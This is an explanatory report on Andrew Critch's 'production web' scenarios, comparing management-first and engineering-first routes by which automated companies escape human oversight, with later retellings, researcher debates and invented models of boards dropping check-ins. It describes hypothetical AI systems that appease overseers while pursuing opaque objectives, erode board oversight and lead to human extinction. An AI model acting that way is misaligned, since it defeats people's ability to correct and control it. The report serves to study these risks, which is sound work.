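# Management-first and engineering-first routes into an AI production web

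## What are the two routes, and what happens in each?

A production web is a group of automated companies that supply one another and can keep operating with no input from people or firms outside the group. The term comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which AI researcher Andrew Critch posted on LessWrong on 31 March 2021. The post tells short fictional stories about how humanity could lose control of its economy, and eventually die out, without any single person, company or machine causing it. Two of the stories differ mainly in the order in which software takes over jobs. In version 1a, "management first", it takes over the work of managers and later that of engineers. Version 1b, "engineering first", reverses this order.

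The stories are thought experiments. Critch gives no dates or probabilities, and he wrote them for researchers who already think about existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The idea of an economy that runs without people is older than his post. He credits the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander with the 2016 phrase "ascended economy", which describes a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) had listed the economic displacement of humans among the hazardous social conditions that AI might create, and Critch later described that entry as a slippery slope from unemployment to extinction. The 2021 post added a detailed sequence of events, and then a second sequence to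 compare with it.

### What makes it a web, and what counts as oversight

Even heavily automated companies today hire people, sell to people and bank with institutions that people manage. Critch's production web consists of companies that could do without people in these roles. They are firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, plus a new generation of "precision manufacturing" companies whose robots can make almost anything once they have a site, a power supply, suitable materials and a first few 3D printers. Other members of the web sell everything the manufacturers need to start, and the manufacturers can make the machines that the other members need.

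Critch and Russell (2023) diagram this loop in *TASRA*, their classification of large-scale risks from AI, and explain why closing it matters. Companies inside a closed loop would have no incentive, either as producers or as buyers, to protect human wellbeing. They compare such a loop to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and what it finds in the sea, needs nothing from people, and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. A web that can do without people may still trade with them for a long time. In the stories, it sells them goods very cheaply, which is partly why nobody stops it early on.

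"Multipolar" scenarios have several AI-enabled superpowers, while "unipolar" scenarios have only one. In the production web the powers are companies, and none of them dominates the rest. Critch and Russell point out that most research on catastrophic AI risk had looked at a single advanced system with the wrong aims. Critch instead attributes the catastrophe in the production web to competitive pressure, the threat of losing business to faster or cheaper rivals. He calls the whole development a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. He therefore claims that the order of events makes no difference to the ending.

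Oversight here means people's practical ability to notice what an automated system is doing, understand it, and stop or change it. A board of directors can lose oversight of a company while keeping its legal right to dismiss the chief executive. This would happen if the chief executive were a piece of software, the board couldn't tell whether its decisions were good, and the company would fail within days of switching it off. In Critch's story, the boards are still in place at the end, where he describes their members as "concerned and overwhelmed".

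### Version 1a: managers first

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with natural language processing, and competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" tools. At first these tools only analyse a company's cash flows, workflows, communications and even the relations between its staff, and recommend more profitable decisions. Then managers discover that they can automate their own jobs almost entirely, including some "soft skills" such as settling conflicts, by having the software direct staff itself. Critch does not mention any decision from above to take this step.

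Variants of the software spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, sometimes up to the chief executive. Companies that keep people in charge of most decisions begin to fall behind, which pushes the others to automate further. As companies approach full automation, they work faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. Over time, the mostly automated companies develop a small economy of trades with one another, called the production web.

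Engineering is automated only after management, when one company in the web develops an "engineer-assistant" version of the software. This version can do software engineering, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the web's companies. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

The rest of the story is about why nobody can intervene. Each company seems to aim at maximising production in its sector, but Critch writes that its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which were trained early in the management-software boom to yield productive business practices. As the companies deal faster, waiting for banks wastes time, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Auditors then lose the paper trail that payments in ordinary money leave, and regulators struggle to work out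 how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Board members become less and less sure whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts are no help, because antitrust law is guided by consumer welfare and consumers are getting plentiful goods at very low prices.

People eventually agree that the companies' objectives conflict with long-term human survival. By then the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too bound up with basic needs to shut down. The companies no longer have to appease people, so less and less of what they do benefits them. In Critch's account, which includes no uprising or attack, the resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, run down until humans can no longer survive.

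### Version 1b: engineers first

Critch wrote 1b by striking out some words in 1a and inserting others, so readers can easily see what he thought had to change.

In the engineering-first route, the algorithm writes code from engineers' plain-language instructions, and companies use it to build "coding assistants". Engineers discover that they can automate their jobs almost entirely by letting the software manage their projects. The software replaces engineers at various levels of expertise, sometimes up to the chief technology officer. Companies that do not heavily automate their software development fall behind.

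Critch then adds a step that 1a lacks. Businesses have to negotiate with customers and other companies, so some of them use the coding assistant to produce automated negotiation software. The story then follows 1a again as automated companies make deals faster, the same industries begin to trade among themselves, and the web forms. One of its members then develops a "manager-assistant", which decides what processes to build next and instructs the coding assistants. Human workers leave within a few years, on the same generous terms. For the regulatory failure that follows, Critch refers the reader back to 1a, and he closes by repeating its last sentence.

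| | Version 1a (management first) | Version 1b (engineering first) |
|---|---|---|
| First tool | Management assistant: recommends business decisions, then directs staff itself | Coding assistant: writes code from plain-language instructions, then manages engineering projects itself |
| Jobs it replaces | Managers at various levels, sometimes chief executives | Engineers at various levels of expertise, sometimes chief technology officers |
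| What laggard firms suffer | Firms that do not heavily automate decision-making fall behind | Firms that do not heavily automate software development fall behind |
| How trade between automated firms begins | Firms with automated decision-making deal faster and more inventively, and start to trade with one another | Some firms use the coding assistant to make negotiation software; the trade then grows as in 1a |
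| Second tool, and when it arrives | Engineer-assistant, from a company in the web, after the web has formed; it can also upgrade the management assistant | Manager-assistant, from a company in the web, after the web has formed; it chooses what to build next and instructs the coding assistants |
| Human workers | Gone from most of the web's companies "within a few years" | The same |
| Ending | Regulators, boards and courts fail to stop the web; resources essential to humans run out; humans die out | The same as 1a, partly by reference to it and partly in identical words |

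### What the edit changed

The negotiation software in version 1b gets only one sentence, but it is important because it connects automated engineering to automated trade. In 1a the first tool already handles business decisions, so companies that use it can start dealing with one another without anything further. A coding assistant doesn't make that possible by itself, so Critch relies on the observation that a company with cheap software can also get software for the other things it does. Version 1b is therefore less purely "engineering first" than its label suggests, since software takes over the managers' work of making deals before the manager-assistant exists.

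People also keep different jobs in the two versions while the web is forming. In 1a, the companies run on automated decisions, but engineers presumably still build and repair the software that makes them, because the tool that can upgrade the management assistant hasn't arrived yet. In 1b, software does the engineering and some of the negotiating, while people choose what to build until the manager-assistant takes over that job. Critch doesn't spell out these intermediate states, but they follow from the second tool's role, which is to improve the first tool in 1a and to direct it in 1b.

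In 1a, the companies acquire their opaque objectives from the training of management software in the early boom years. Version 1b has an early boom only in coding tools, and Critch condenses this part of the story into a reference to 1a, so it is unclear where the companies in 1b get their objectives. The objectives might come from the negotiation software, from the manager-assistant when it finally appears, or from the people who were still giving the instructions when the web formed. The answer affects how far those people could have corrected the objectives.

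Critch doesn't say which route is faster. Both stories open with "someday", and the only duration either gives is "within a few years", for the replacement of the web's human workers. That phrase is the same in both versions, so it doesn't favour either order. Critch classes both as stories that play out slowly, asks readers not to focus on how fast the technology takes off, and explicitly takes no position on how quickly such a story could unfold in reality.

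The post contains two more variants. In 1c, some banks automate themselves and so keep the web as a customer. In 1d, software organisations that trade in a new digital currency go through much the same developments in a year or two.

### How later versions changed the order

In 2023, Critch and Russell retold only the management-first story of the production web. They called it "Story 1b", which can be confusing because that label meant the engineering-first story in 2021.

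This story begins almost as before. The management assistant recommends profitable decisions, and Critch and Russell add that these also bring good publicity and networking opportunities for the managers themselves, which gives a manager a private reason to follow the software's advice. The larger change is to the engineering tool. In the 2021 version, a company inside the web developed it after the web had formed. Here, a company develops it as soon as management software has spread throughout industry, before any web exists. Within a few years software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people, and employers gradually adopt them. Some companies keep human workers out of idealism and fall behind because they can't match their rivals' prices. Eventually almost every company either automates fully or closes. The closed pattern of trade begins to emerge only after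 that, with freight and logistics added to the list of industries.

Moving that one step removes most of what was distinctive about the route. In the 2021 version, automated managers run companies and trade with one another for a period while human engineers may still be looking after the software. In the 2023 version, the software can upgrade itself before the companies turn to one another, so human managers and engineers are both gone by the time the web appears. Critch and Russell's four-step summary of their story mentions neither profession, and an engineering-first story would fit it just as well. In the summary, AI spreads while it is useful to its users; competition drives institutions to hand over control, by automating internally and by preferring automated partners; people can't agree on when to slow down; and the closed loop leaves the companies with no reason to look after anyone.

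Two other changes make the retelling a poor substitute for the original. The companies now pursue a vague mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status instead of production. The software learned this objective by imitating human business leaders, which ties the story more closely to the automation of management. The ending is also more open. Resources run down at an alarming rate, and humanity has to decide when and how to shut the web down physically. At best, people manage an orderly shutdown, followed by decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, there is a war with the companies, or people die out before they can organise a defence.

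*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI risks from the French Center for AI Safety, describes a third order of events. An appendix retells the production web, crediting both of the earlier texts. It starts with machinery already in use, such as self-steering tractors, warehouse robots and high-frequency trading, and companies then automate one department at a time. In its example, a supply chain company begins with algorithms that suggest prices and purchases, then automates production scheduling, followed by logistics and customer service, without anyone planning a fully automated company.

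Trade among automated firms also starts from a small advantage, the speed of their replies. A steel manufacturer's purchasing system asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore. Most need hours or days to answer because salespeople have to check the stock and consult a manager, but a few automated suppliers reply at once with a price and a delivery date. Within months the system buys only from those few. Of all the versions, this one has the most concrete account of how automated companies come to prefer one another, and it doesn't require them to be especially good at negotiating.

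In Grey and Segerie's story, companies automate management late, and for a different reason than in 1a, where managers hand over their work because the software can do it for them. Here, managers try to supervise the purchasing system but can't keep up, because it places hundreds of orders while they are still reviewing the first batch. They can't slow it down either, since competitors' systems respond to the market in real time, so the company automates "the management layer too". The story has no separate step for automating software engineering. It allows for either one decisive catastrophe or a slow accumulation of failures.

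The management layer goes last in this order, but Grey and Segerie suggest that automated systems might direct workers well before then. These systems might hire people through gig platforms and send instructions to their phones, down to which boxes to carry to which loading dock. A warehouse worker may then take instructions from software while executives at the same company still approve business decisions. Directing staff and approving business decisions, which Critch's management assistant takes over together, can therefore pass to machines at quite different times.

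## Does the order change where the story ends?

Critch, Russell, Grey and Segerie have told the production web story in several different orders, and the automated companies end up outside human control in all of them. Critch chose the idea because its ending doesn't depend on the order. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates this with a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different points. Someone may wander off for a moment, but the others keep going and the straggler catches up. An observer could predict the group's arrival without knowing who would lead.

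### Competition as a control loop

Critch reasons that a process this hard to divert probably has a control loop, a feedback mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects room temperature. In the production web, that mechanism is competition, because people are slower than the software and robots that could replace them. If a company replaces its managers and keeps its engineers, the engineers slow it down and it gains by replacing them next, and the same holds if it replaces the engineers first. Critch writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" which job is automated first, "as long as they both eventually get automated so they can be executed faster". He makes the same point about the banks in version 1c.

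Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised new work in the field for the Alignment Newsletter, gave a compact version of the argument. A breakthrough lets companies automate most jobs of one kind, which he labels JOBTYPE, with management as the example. Automated companies start trading with one another, and a few of them later develop software to automate a second kind, OTHERJOB, with engineering as the example. Swapping the two examples gives version 1b, and Shah called this the defining feature of Critch's concept.

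Shah's template is a little simpler than the stories because it leaves out the negotiation software that 1b needs. So not every pair of jobs can fill its blanks. Automating accountancy first, for example, would start a web only if it made trade between automated companies faster, or gave companies a cheap way to get software that did. Management and engineering both meet this condition, though engineering does so indirectly.

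### What the claim leaves open

Someone could accept that both routes end in the same place and still have good reason to prefer one. It might take longer, or people might have a better chance of stopping it, because they have more time or because its dangers are easier to see.

Critch argues only that both routes end the same way, but another part of his 2021 post suggests that the chance of stopping the process varies. He compares wars that automated weapons systems fight within moments with wars that drag on. He grants that slow wars give people more chances to make peace, so extinction might be more likely in a fast war, although a slow one could still kill everybody. The same reasoning applies equally to economies.

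Even the claim that both orders lead to the same ending depends on several conditions, including that software takes over both management and engineering. Critch acknowledges this condition with "as long as", but competition can only reward companies for using software that exists and works. If progress stalled halfway, the order would matter a great deal, because the division of work that the stories treat as temporary would become permanent.

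The argument also depends on companies adopting the more efficient option when it appears. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who made everyone he mentored study the post, doubted this in a comment under it. He wrote that Critch assumes a significant part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. He expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these problems.

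The story requires competition strong enough to push companies past the halfway point, but it doesn't require every company to automate. A web could grow alongside firms that hadn't automated, as long as it could still buy the land, power and materials it needed.

 

The strength of competition probably varies. Critch himself cites policy work from 2020 which found that companies sometimes race towards higher safety standards, and that competition plays out differently across industries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, restates the stronger assumption, predicting that competitors will outpace anyone who refuses to let AI guide decisions, but the passage doesn't measure how quickly. If Shimi is right, some companies could stay half-automated for years, and it would matter during that time which half they had automated.

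The last condition is that nobody intervenes successfully in between, though the stories do include attempts. In Critch's 1c, governments demand detailed reports from the companies and their banks. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose influence. By the time people ask for a shutdown, governments could achieve it only through civil war. In Grey and Segerie's retelling, several governments pass laws requiring human oversight of major business decisions, and the automated industries stop trading with those countries or leave. Politicians take the blame for the lost jobs and tax revenue. In both cases, governments act after automated companies have become very important to the economy. The stories plausibly explain why late action fails, but they cover early action much less.

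### An invented example

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each route has a window, which opens when people first have reason to stop the process and closes when they no longer can. Suppose also that people have a constant 20% a year rate of stopping it. The probability that the process survives a window of T years is then e^(-0.2T). (A constant rate of 20% a year gives an 18% chance of a stop within any single year, because the rate applies only for as long as the process is still running.)

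To illustrate with made-up numbers, the process survives a two-year window with probability e^-0.4, about 67%, and a five-year window with probability e^-1, about 37%. The two routes have the same ending, but the one with the shorter window reaches it almost twice as often. Either route might have the longer window.

A route's chance of surviving depends on the yearly rate at which people stop it, multiplied by the number of years it takes. A two-year route that alarmed people enough to raise the rate to 50% a year would survive with probability e^-1, the same as the five-year route at 20%. A fast route with obvious dangers can therefore be as safe as a slow one that people notice less.

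The rate might also fall over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that people come to depend on automated processes that "no longer permit easy unwinding" and lose the skills they would need to take back control. If the invented rate starts at 20% a year and halves every two years, extra time helps much less than it would at a constant rate.

| Invented rate of stopping the process | Survives a two-year window | Survives a five-year window |
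|---|---|---|
| Constant 20% a year | 67% | 37% |
| 20% a year at first, halving every two years | 75% | 62% |

In the lower row, the process would have a 56% chance of surviving even if the window were endless, because most opportunities to stop it come early. A slow route is much safer only if people remain able to intervene along the way.

The calculation also assumes that a stop is permanent. That assumption can fail, as in Critch's restaurant example, where the walker who wanders off comes back. If a country banned automated management for two years and then lifted the ban, the ban would lengthen the window, but competition would still push in the same direction afterwards.

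### Would honest AI advisers prevent the ending?

So far this report has treated the AI systems as interchangeable. In the comments under Critch's post, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the outcome depends on their quality. She thought the stories went wrong because the management assistants don't serve the goals of the people who own and use them. If they did, neither route would need to end in disaster.

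Kosoy granted that AI systems loyal to different users might still damage one another's interests, and that loyal systems might have to compete with disloyal ones already in use. But she suggested that people could delegate the design of cooperative AI to their existing loyal systems. Critch asked her to name one decision in the stories that showed a system was badly misaligned with its user, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made the same decision. He agreed that the failure he had in mind was harmful interactions between systems with different users.

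Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, made the objection more concrete. He argued that if AI systems were loyal enough not to lie to their users about an approaching extinction, they would warn governments and companies that everyone, including their own leaders, was going to die. He also said that a handful of powers have most of the relevant influence. He put the combined output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over 40 trillion dollars and China's at over 14 trillion, in a world economy of over 130 trillion, with AI and computing even more concentrated. These governments already regulate companies, and invade small countries, for much lesser reasons. They are few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to accept a large cost for safety. The one exception Shulman allowed was that AI might let small firms or countries match the great powers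 before the great powers could block them.

Critch replied that there was at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each keep reducing their control over their technology until humans died out against their will. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3% at most. He also gave an example of how leaders might miss the moment to act. A subculture within one country starts to favour efficient business over human values, in steps too small to prompt a meeting between governments. By the time the subculture's productivity threatens a rival country, the leaders of its own country can no longer suppress it, and the rival copies it. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with loyal advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

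Another commenter suggested that advisers could be honest but wrong. A government might trust military AI because AI does well in other fields, and the AI might recommend a threat that leads to a war nobody wants. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand irreversible decisions to systems that were so bad at forecasting.

Warnings to company owners look weaker than warnings to governments. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economics paper, uses a mathematical model in which every firm can see how automation reduces workers' income and therefore total spending. Firms still automate more than they would if they could agree on a level, because each firm gets the savings from its own automation while all firms share the loss of customers' spending. The harm in the model is lost sales rather than extinction, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about the market. Still, it is a good reason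 to doubt that a well-informed board would stop on its own. It is a much weaker argument against Shulman, because governments can impose a limit on every firm at once.

Shah wrote that the stories would stop being very plausible if either people's inability to coordinate or the AI systems' misalignment became much less severe, and Critch agreed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sided with Kosoy on alignment and also thought the differences between the stories would do little to change the odds of a war or a space race.

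None of them compared the two routes on this point, but their argument has different consequences for each. In the management-first route, the first tool to spread is the one that would have to give the warning. A management assistant reads a company's cash flows and communications, so it could notice early that most of the company's customers were other machines. An honest assistant could tell the directors while people still did the engineering, but a dishonest one would control much of what the directors knew from the start.

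In the engineering-first route, the coding assistant is exposed to less of the business, and human managers can still learn about the company's trade from one another. The systems that most need to be honest about trade are the negotiation software and, later, the manager-assistant. Faults in the coding assistant could pass into the negotiation software it writes. People would have more time before they had to trust software with business decisions, but they would be relying on software that other software had written.

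### Critch's later essays on steering the order

Critch has twice tried to influence the order, which would be pointless if it made no difference. *"Tech company singularities", and steering them to reduce x-risk* (2022) describes a "fully general tech company", one that could become a world leader in almost any industry with about a year of effort if its board and chief executive chose to. A tech company singularity is the point at which a company gains this ability. Critch expected one between 2027 and 2033.

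Critch compares this event with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He particularly fears autonomous AGI, which sets its own goals. If a company became fully general before AGI arrived, it could support regulation against autonomous AGI, or build AGI that remained a controllable product. Critch calls these two outcomes humanity's best chance for survival. To make them more likely, he wants scientists, regulators, investors and the public to shame companies that build flashy autonomous agents, so that companies concentrate on useful tools.

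Here Critch treats the order of events as something to steer. This order concerns company abilities and AGI, not managers and engineers as in the production web. But the definition keeps a board and a chief executive who make the choice, which fits the middle of the engineering-first route better than the middle of the management-first one. Critch doesn't draw that connection, and he ends by referring readers to the production web post as a reminder that people would still not be safe.

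The second essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), returns directly to the production web. Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He attributed about 35 percentage points of the risk to losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and another 50 to "industrial dehumanization", in which industries automate until they can sustain an economy without people. His 2021 estimate was much lower, at 10% or more, but it covered a different event.

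Critch divides the economy into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy contains the industries needed to make and maintain machines, which are largely those of the production web. The human economy contains industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Critch wants the human economy to gain enough from AI "over the next 5 years or so" to keep pace with machines, and he wants it to include companies with a commercial interest in keeping people alive. He co-founded a healthcare AI company, so he has a stake in this advice.

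The essay also contains a new answer to Kosoy and Shulman. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity, out of selfishness, short-sightedness, dislike of humans or a belief that machines are worthy successors, and obedient AI would obey these people too. As one reader commented, the weakness of this answer is that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most wealth and political power. The reader thought the harder problem would be agreeing that extinction was approaching and what to do about it, and that AI could help with both. When another reader asked how people could keep influence over regulation without economic, political or military power, Critch said he had no model for that, and that people would have to keep some such power to survive.

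His proposals fit his 2021 argument if they aim to weaken competition and keep automated companies from forming a closed loop, rather than to pick a safer order for automating jobs. Two of them would still affect particular jobs. He would ban fully automated AI research and development but allow a broad range of other AI uses, and the ban would block one of the last steps in automating engineering. He also lists government policies that require human involvement in industry, partly for accountability, which would probably keep some managers in place. He doesn't say in either essay whether he would rather see managers or engineers replaced first.

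## How would people lose oversight if management were automated first?

Critch's management-first story begins with software that gives advice and ends with directors who can't tell whether their own companies still serve anyone. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes little of what happens in between. Critch added one missing step in the comments, when Paul Christiano asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't discuss the problem with its board. Readers have to infer the rest of the sequence, which has roughly five stages.

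| Stage | What people still do | What they have lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software advises | Managers weigh its recommendations against what they know | Very little | Version 1a |
| 2. Managers accept by default | Managers can refuse a recommendation but seldom do | The habit of forming their own view first | Inference |
| 3. Software instructs staff | Executives still set targets | First-hand reports from people who manage people | Version 1a for the step, inference for the loss |
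| 4. The board drops its check-ins | Directors set broad aims and can dismiss the chief executive | The chance to correct decisions before they take effect | Critch's comments |
| 5. The board sees only what the software reports | Directors keep every legal right | Any independent way to test the reports | Mostly inference, though auditors lose their paper trail in 1a |

### Why managers would stop checking the advice

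A manager who only receives advice from an AI keeps the right to decide, but she can lose effective control when the advice is good. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because anything she picked herself would probably be worse. In the paper's example, shareholders have limited control over directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

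Their model needs only a few quantities. Put a manager in the superior's place and a management assistant in the subordinate's. The manager learns enough to choose well with probability m, and the assistant with probability s. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the assistant is informed, she accepts its proposal, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the proposals suit her. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Learning costs her g(m), so her expected payoff is

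mB + (1 − m)sαB − g(m).

The manager studies projects until the gain from a little more study, (1 − sα)B, no longer exceeds the effort it takes. That gain shrinks as the assistant becomes better informed or its proposals suit her better, so a good assistant gives a sensible manager a reason to learn less about the projects.

With the invented values B = 1 and α = 0.8 and a learning cost of m²/2, her best choice is m = 1 − 0.8s.

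| | Assistant informed half the time | Assistant informed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the manager settles from her own knowledge | 60% | 24% |
| Projects the assistant settles | 20% | 72% |
| Projects that lapse because neither knows enough | 20% | 4% |
| Manager's payoff | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The manager has the same rights in both columns and is better off in the second, so she isn't negligent in reviewing less. But her calculation depends on α staying at 0.8. If the assistant's proposals drifted until α was 0.3 and she still assumed 0.8, her payoff would fall to 0.43, lower than with the worse assistant. She would also be slower to notice, because she now carefully reviews a quarter of the projects instead of more than half.

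Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates without any change in the rules, and two of them, overload and urgency, fit automated management well. An overloaded superior has little time to learn about each decision and ends up endorsing many poor projects. In one respect, software ought to be easier to supervise than people. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him makes less effort, which gives her a reason to leave him alone. Software presumably doesn't get discouraged, so a company could check it as often as it liked and lose only the time spent checking.

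### What happened when recruiters overruled a test

Managers don't always defer to software. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test, and an algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Employers encouraged recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whom they liked. The study counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Across 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires, exceptions averaged 22% of the maximum possible.

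The exceptions turned out badly. The test had lengthened new workers' stays by about 25%, which mattered to firms where the typical worker left after 99 days. Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. The study also compared red-rated workers hired as exceptions with better-rated people from the same pool who were hired only in a later month. The greens hired later stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. For yellow-rated exceptions, the difference was only 4% and too noisy to rely on. Where the firms recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that recruiters were giving up longer stays to get more productive workers.

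They couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicants turned the job down. The pattern held when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely. They also warn that managers' private knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

The study supports only part of stage two. These recruiters kept overruling the software, so acceptance by default didn't develop on its own. But their employers could now measure the harm from overruling. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that such firms may want to limit managers' discretion, though they didn't observe any firm doing so and thought that limits might demoralise managers. A firm that followed the suggestion would reach stage two by instruction, and would have good evidence for doing so.

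This evidence is biased, though, because the test's provider advertised it as a way to reduce staff turnover, and turnover was the main measure on which the exceptions looked bad. If a recruiter valued something that neither turnover nor output captured, her judgement would look like a mistake in the data. A hiring test is also simpler than a management assistant, and its results show up within months. It would take longer to find out whether an executive had been wrong to overrule a plan for a new factory.

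### When staff take their instructions from software

Some firms already use software to assign and monitor work. When managers let it direct their staff entirely, as in version 1a, they save a great deal of time, but this also affects what the people at the top can find out.

Directors learn about a company largely through its managers. A manager hears that a supplier is cutting corners or that a team has stopped believing in its targets, and some of this reaches the board. Once software gives the instructions, staff report their problems to it instead. In the model above, this makes independent learning harder for the manager. If it doubled her cost of learning, she would settle 12% of projects from her own knowledge instead of 24%, even though she trusted the assistant no more than before.

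The company also loses the people who could take the work back. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from an AI lab at the bank Santander, proposes a scoring protocol that makes a firm count such losses before it automates a role. One score covers tacit knowledge, the judgement that people build up through experience and can't fully write down. A role that scores at least 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 stays with a person. In the paper's example, a senior role with five years' experience, a lot of expert judgement and costly errors scores about 0.56, so this test alone wouldn't stop the firm from automating it.

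They also assume that the score rises by 0.03 a year, because knowledge fades while software handles the routine cases. At that rate the same role would reach 0.71 after five years. The protocol looks up to five years ahead and would flag the role for a second look at that point, but by then the firm might have nobody left who could do the job. The scores illustrate how a firm could weigh the loss carefully and still approve it, but they rest on the judgement of the lab's own experts and on invented roles, so they can't show how fast managers' knowledge fades.

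### Why the board would give up its check-ins

In Critch's answer to Christiano, the automated chief executive and the board at first hold "alignment check-ins", meetings in which the directors review its decisions and correct its aims. Over time the board comes to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, and as the reason the company is falling behind. So the directors increasingly tell the system to act without them. If it warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead anyway because "done is better than perfect". Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

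In this account the chief executive never seizes anything. The directors give up their oversight by an explicit instruction, and the software obeys it.

Suppose two firms buy from the same suppliers, who change their offers every day. Firm A's automated chief executive may answer only after a weekly check-in with its directors, while firm B's answers daily. In a 13-week quarter, A can answer 13 times and B about 91 times. If a good offer stays open for a single day, A can take at most one in seven of them. A's directors could match B by meeting every day, but with two-hour meetings each director would spend 182 hours a quarter on check-ins instead of 26.

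A compromise is to let the software answer daily and to review the week's seven answers afterwards. This keeps B's speed but takes as much review time as A. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop or reverse him later, but she does so only when she would gain more than she would lose by reversing him.

The compromise is weaker than it looks, because the cost of reversal depends on how much has happened since the decision. After a week, a supplier may have bought materials and turned other customers away. If undoing a deal costs more than the board could ever gain by it, the directors will never undo one, and their right to do so has no effect on the company. Reviewing seven answers a week is also easy work. A system that made thousands of deals a week would leave the board with a sample or a summary, and the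 system itself might well choose the sample. (Engineers who review code that AI writes run into a similar limit.)

The competitive side of Critch's account is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In this invented example, higher numbers are better for a board.

| | Board B keeps check-ins | Board B drops check-ins |
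|---|---|---|
| Board A keeps check-ins | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Board A drops check-ins | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gains a point by dropping its check-ins whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop them and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both kept them.

Boards might keep their oversight if their companies compete repeatedly. Suppose A and B compete every quarter, and A keeps its check-ins until B drops them, then drops its own for good. If B drops its check-ins, it gains one point that quarter and loses one point in every later quarter. B therefore does at least as well by keeping them if it values next quarter's points at least half as much as this quarter's, as most companies presumably do. But this requires A to see whether B has dropped its check-ins, which is hard because board meetings are private. With thirty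 rivals instead of one, at least one is also likely to be tempted to drop them.

An open agreement would solve the problem of trust, but Critch says antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, is one reason boards fail to make one. A public rule would work better. If dropping check-ins carried a penalty of more than one point, each board would score higher by keeping them, whatever the other board did.

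The table also assumes that a board gains by dropping its check-ins. If the unsupervised system wasted or diverted more than a point's worth of the company's money, each board would keep them out of self-interest, and there would be no dilemma. Christiano thought Critch had skipped over this.

### Is the chief executive simply misaligned?

Christiano didn't accept that the chief executive in Critch's account was loyal. A system that keeps him "locally happy" with its decisions while drifting further from what he really wants was, in Christiano's view, a textbook case of misalignment. He would expect this outcome if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies gave the job to existing machine-learning systems. He compared the system to a person who takes your property and won't give it back when you ask, and whom you can stop only with daily checks that make them too slow to be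 useful. He argued that such a person is not working for you.

The main mystery for Christiano was why the shareholders do so badly out of the systems they delegate to. A company with truly loyal software could automate fully, trade as fast as anyone and still spend the proceeds as its shareholders wished. He thought that competition punished such spending very slowly. By his estimate, someone who saved 95% of their income while the average was 99% would lose only about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss comes out even smaller, at about 31%.)

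Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he thought that ignoring human values could bring a real advantage early on, while companies were still racing to automate. Christiano's estimate also doesn't settle the question of check-ins, because it covers only the money a company spends on people. Check-ins take time, and a firm that answers late may lose the whole deal.

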